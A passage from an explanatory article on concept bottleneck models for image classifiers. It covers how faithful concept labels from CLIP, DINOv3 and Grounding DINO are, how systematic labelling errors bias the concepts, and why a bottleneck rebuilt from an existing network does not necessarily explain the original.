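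More generally, if the activations vary in only m dimensions and the original head is linear, m random readings are enough to reproduce its predictions exactly. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, bottlenecks with named concepts were only slightly more accurate than bottlenecks with the same number of random readings.

Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore test the concept layer directly. They call it faithful if its outputs match the true concepts in the task's images, so here the term describes whether the concept names are accurate, not how the logits are computed. Their artificial images show single objects, such as a red striped square, whose class depends on shape, colour and texture. They compare a classifier trained on the concept layer's outputs with a fixed rule that maps the true concepts to the classes. The rule works only if each output matches the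 concept it is named after. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing the class would give about 3%.

| Source of the concept labels | Concepts | Class, trained classifier | Class, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, visually different images | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
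| DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, even where the concepts were badly wrong. Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text queries, had a concept accuracy of 85% but scored only 4% with the fixed rule. It often failed to detect concepts that were present, and even a detector that always outputs "absent" can score high on concept accuracy when most concepts are absent from most images. Geometric shapes on a white background are also unlike the photographs it was trained on, so the 4% is probably not typical of its performance.

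One cause of these failures is that the concept layer learned a concept from images that look different from the task's images. Analysts can estimate this risk without concept labels for the task by training a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. The easier the sets were to separate, the larger the error in the concepts, with a correlation above 0.9.

The other cause is systematic labelling errors. Random errors can cancel out during training. If c̃ is the label given to an image, c the true label and a the activation vector, the errors do no harm when

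E[(c̃ − c) a] = 0

where E is the average over images. Suppose a "water" channel is 1 in two of four images and 0 in the others. If a labelling model wrongly adds "boat" to both water images, the average is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, and the concept layer learns to treat water as evidence of a boat. If it wrongly adds "boat" to one of them and wrongly removes it from the other, the average is zero.

Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labelling models by the correlation between labelling errors and activations. Grounding DINO was the best of the three by that measure, but it did by far the worst with the fixed rule. The correlation alone is therefore a poor guide, since it doesn't measure how large the errors are. Calculating it also requires the true labels, which post-hoc models are meant to do without.

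### A rebuilt model is a different model

In a bottleneck model, the coefficients in the explanation are the numbers from which the model computes its logits, so the explanation uses the same concepts as the decision. However, a concept's name may not match what the concept represents. FaCT describes one concept as limbs and another as a person in a sports shirt, but automatic naming labelled them "flexible" and "rugby", even after the researchers chose the best of three suggestions. The names did not affect the concepts' contributions, which were exact. Similarly, Sinha and Zhang cite a study in which bottleneck models still reported a concept after researchers had hidden the part of the image that contained it.

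A bottleneck built from an existing classifier is a new model, so understanding it doesn't necessarily explain the original. De Santis and colleagues' bottleneck was 4 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than the original network, so the two must disagree on at least 4% of the images. Even with equal accuracy, two models that are each right 76% of the time could disagree on 48% of the images if they made their mistakes on different ones. A better check is how often the new model repeats the original's predictions, including its errors, though even identical predictions could have different causes.

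Some methods deliberately change the evidence a classifier uses. In *Concepts from Representations*, a language model scores the concepts for the bottleneck and gives low scores to shortcuts such as the background, so that they can be discarded. This may produce a better classifier, but it would hide the fault in a network that recognises wolves by the snow. The rebuilt model would have no snow concept, so its explanations would correctly describe its own decisions but wouldn't show that the original network relies on snow.
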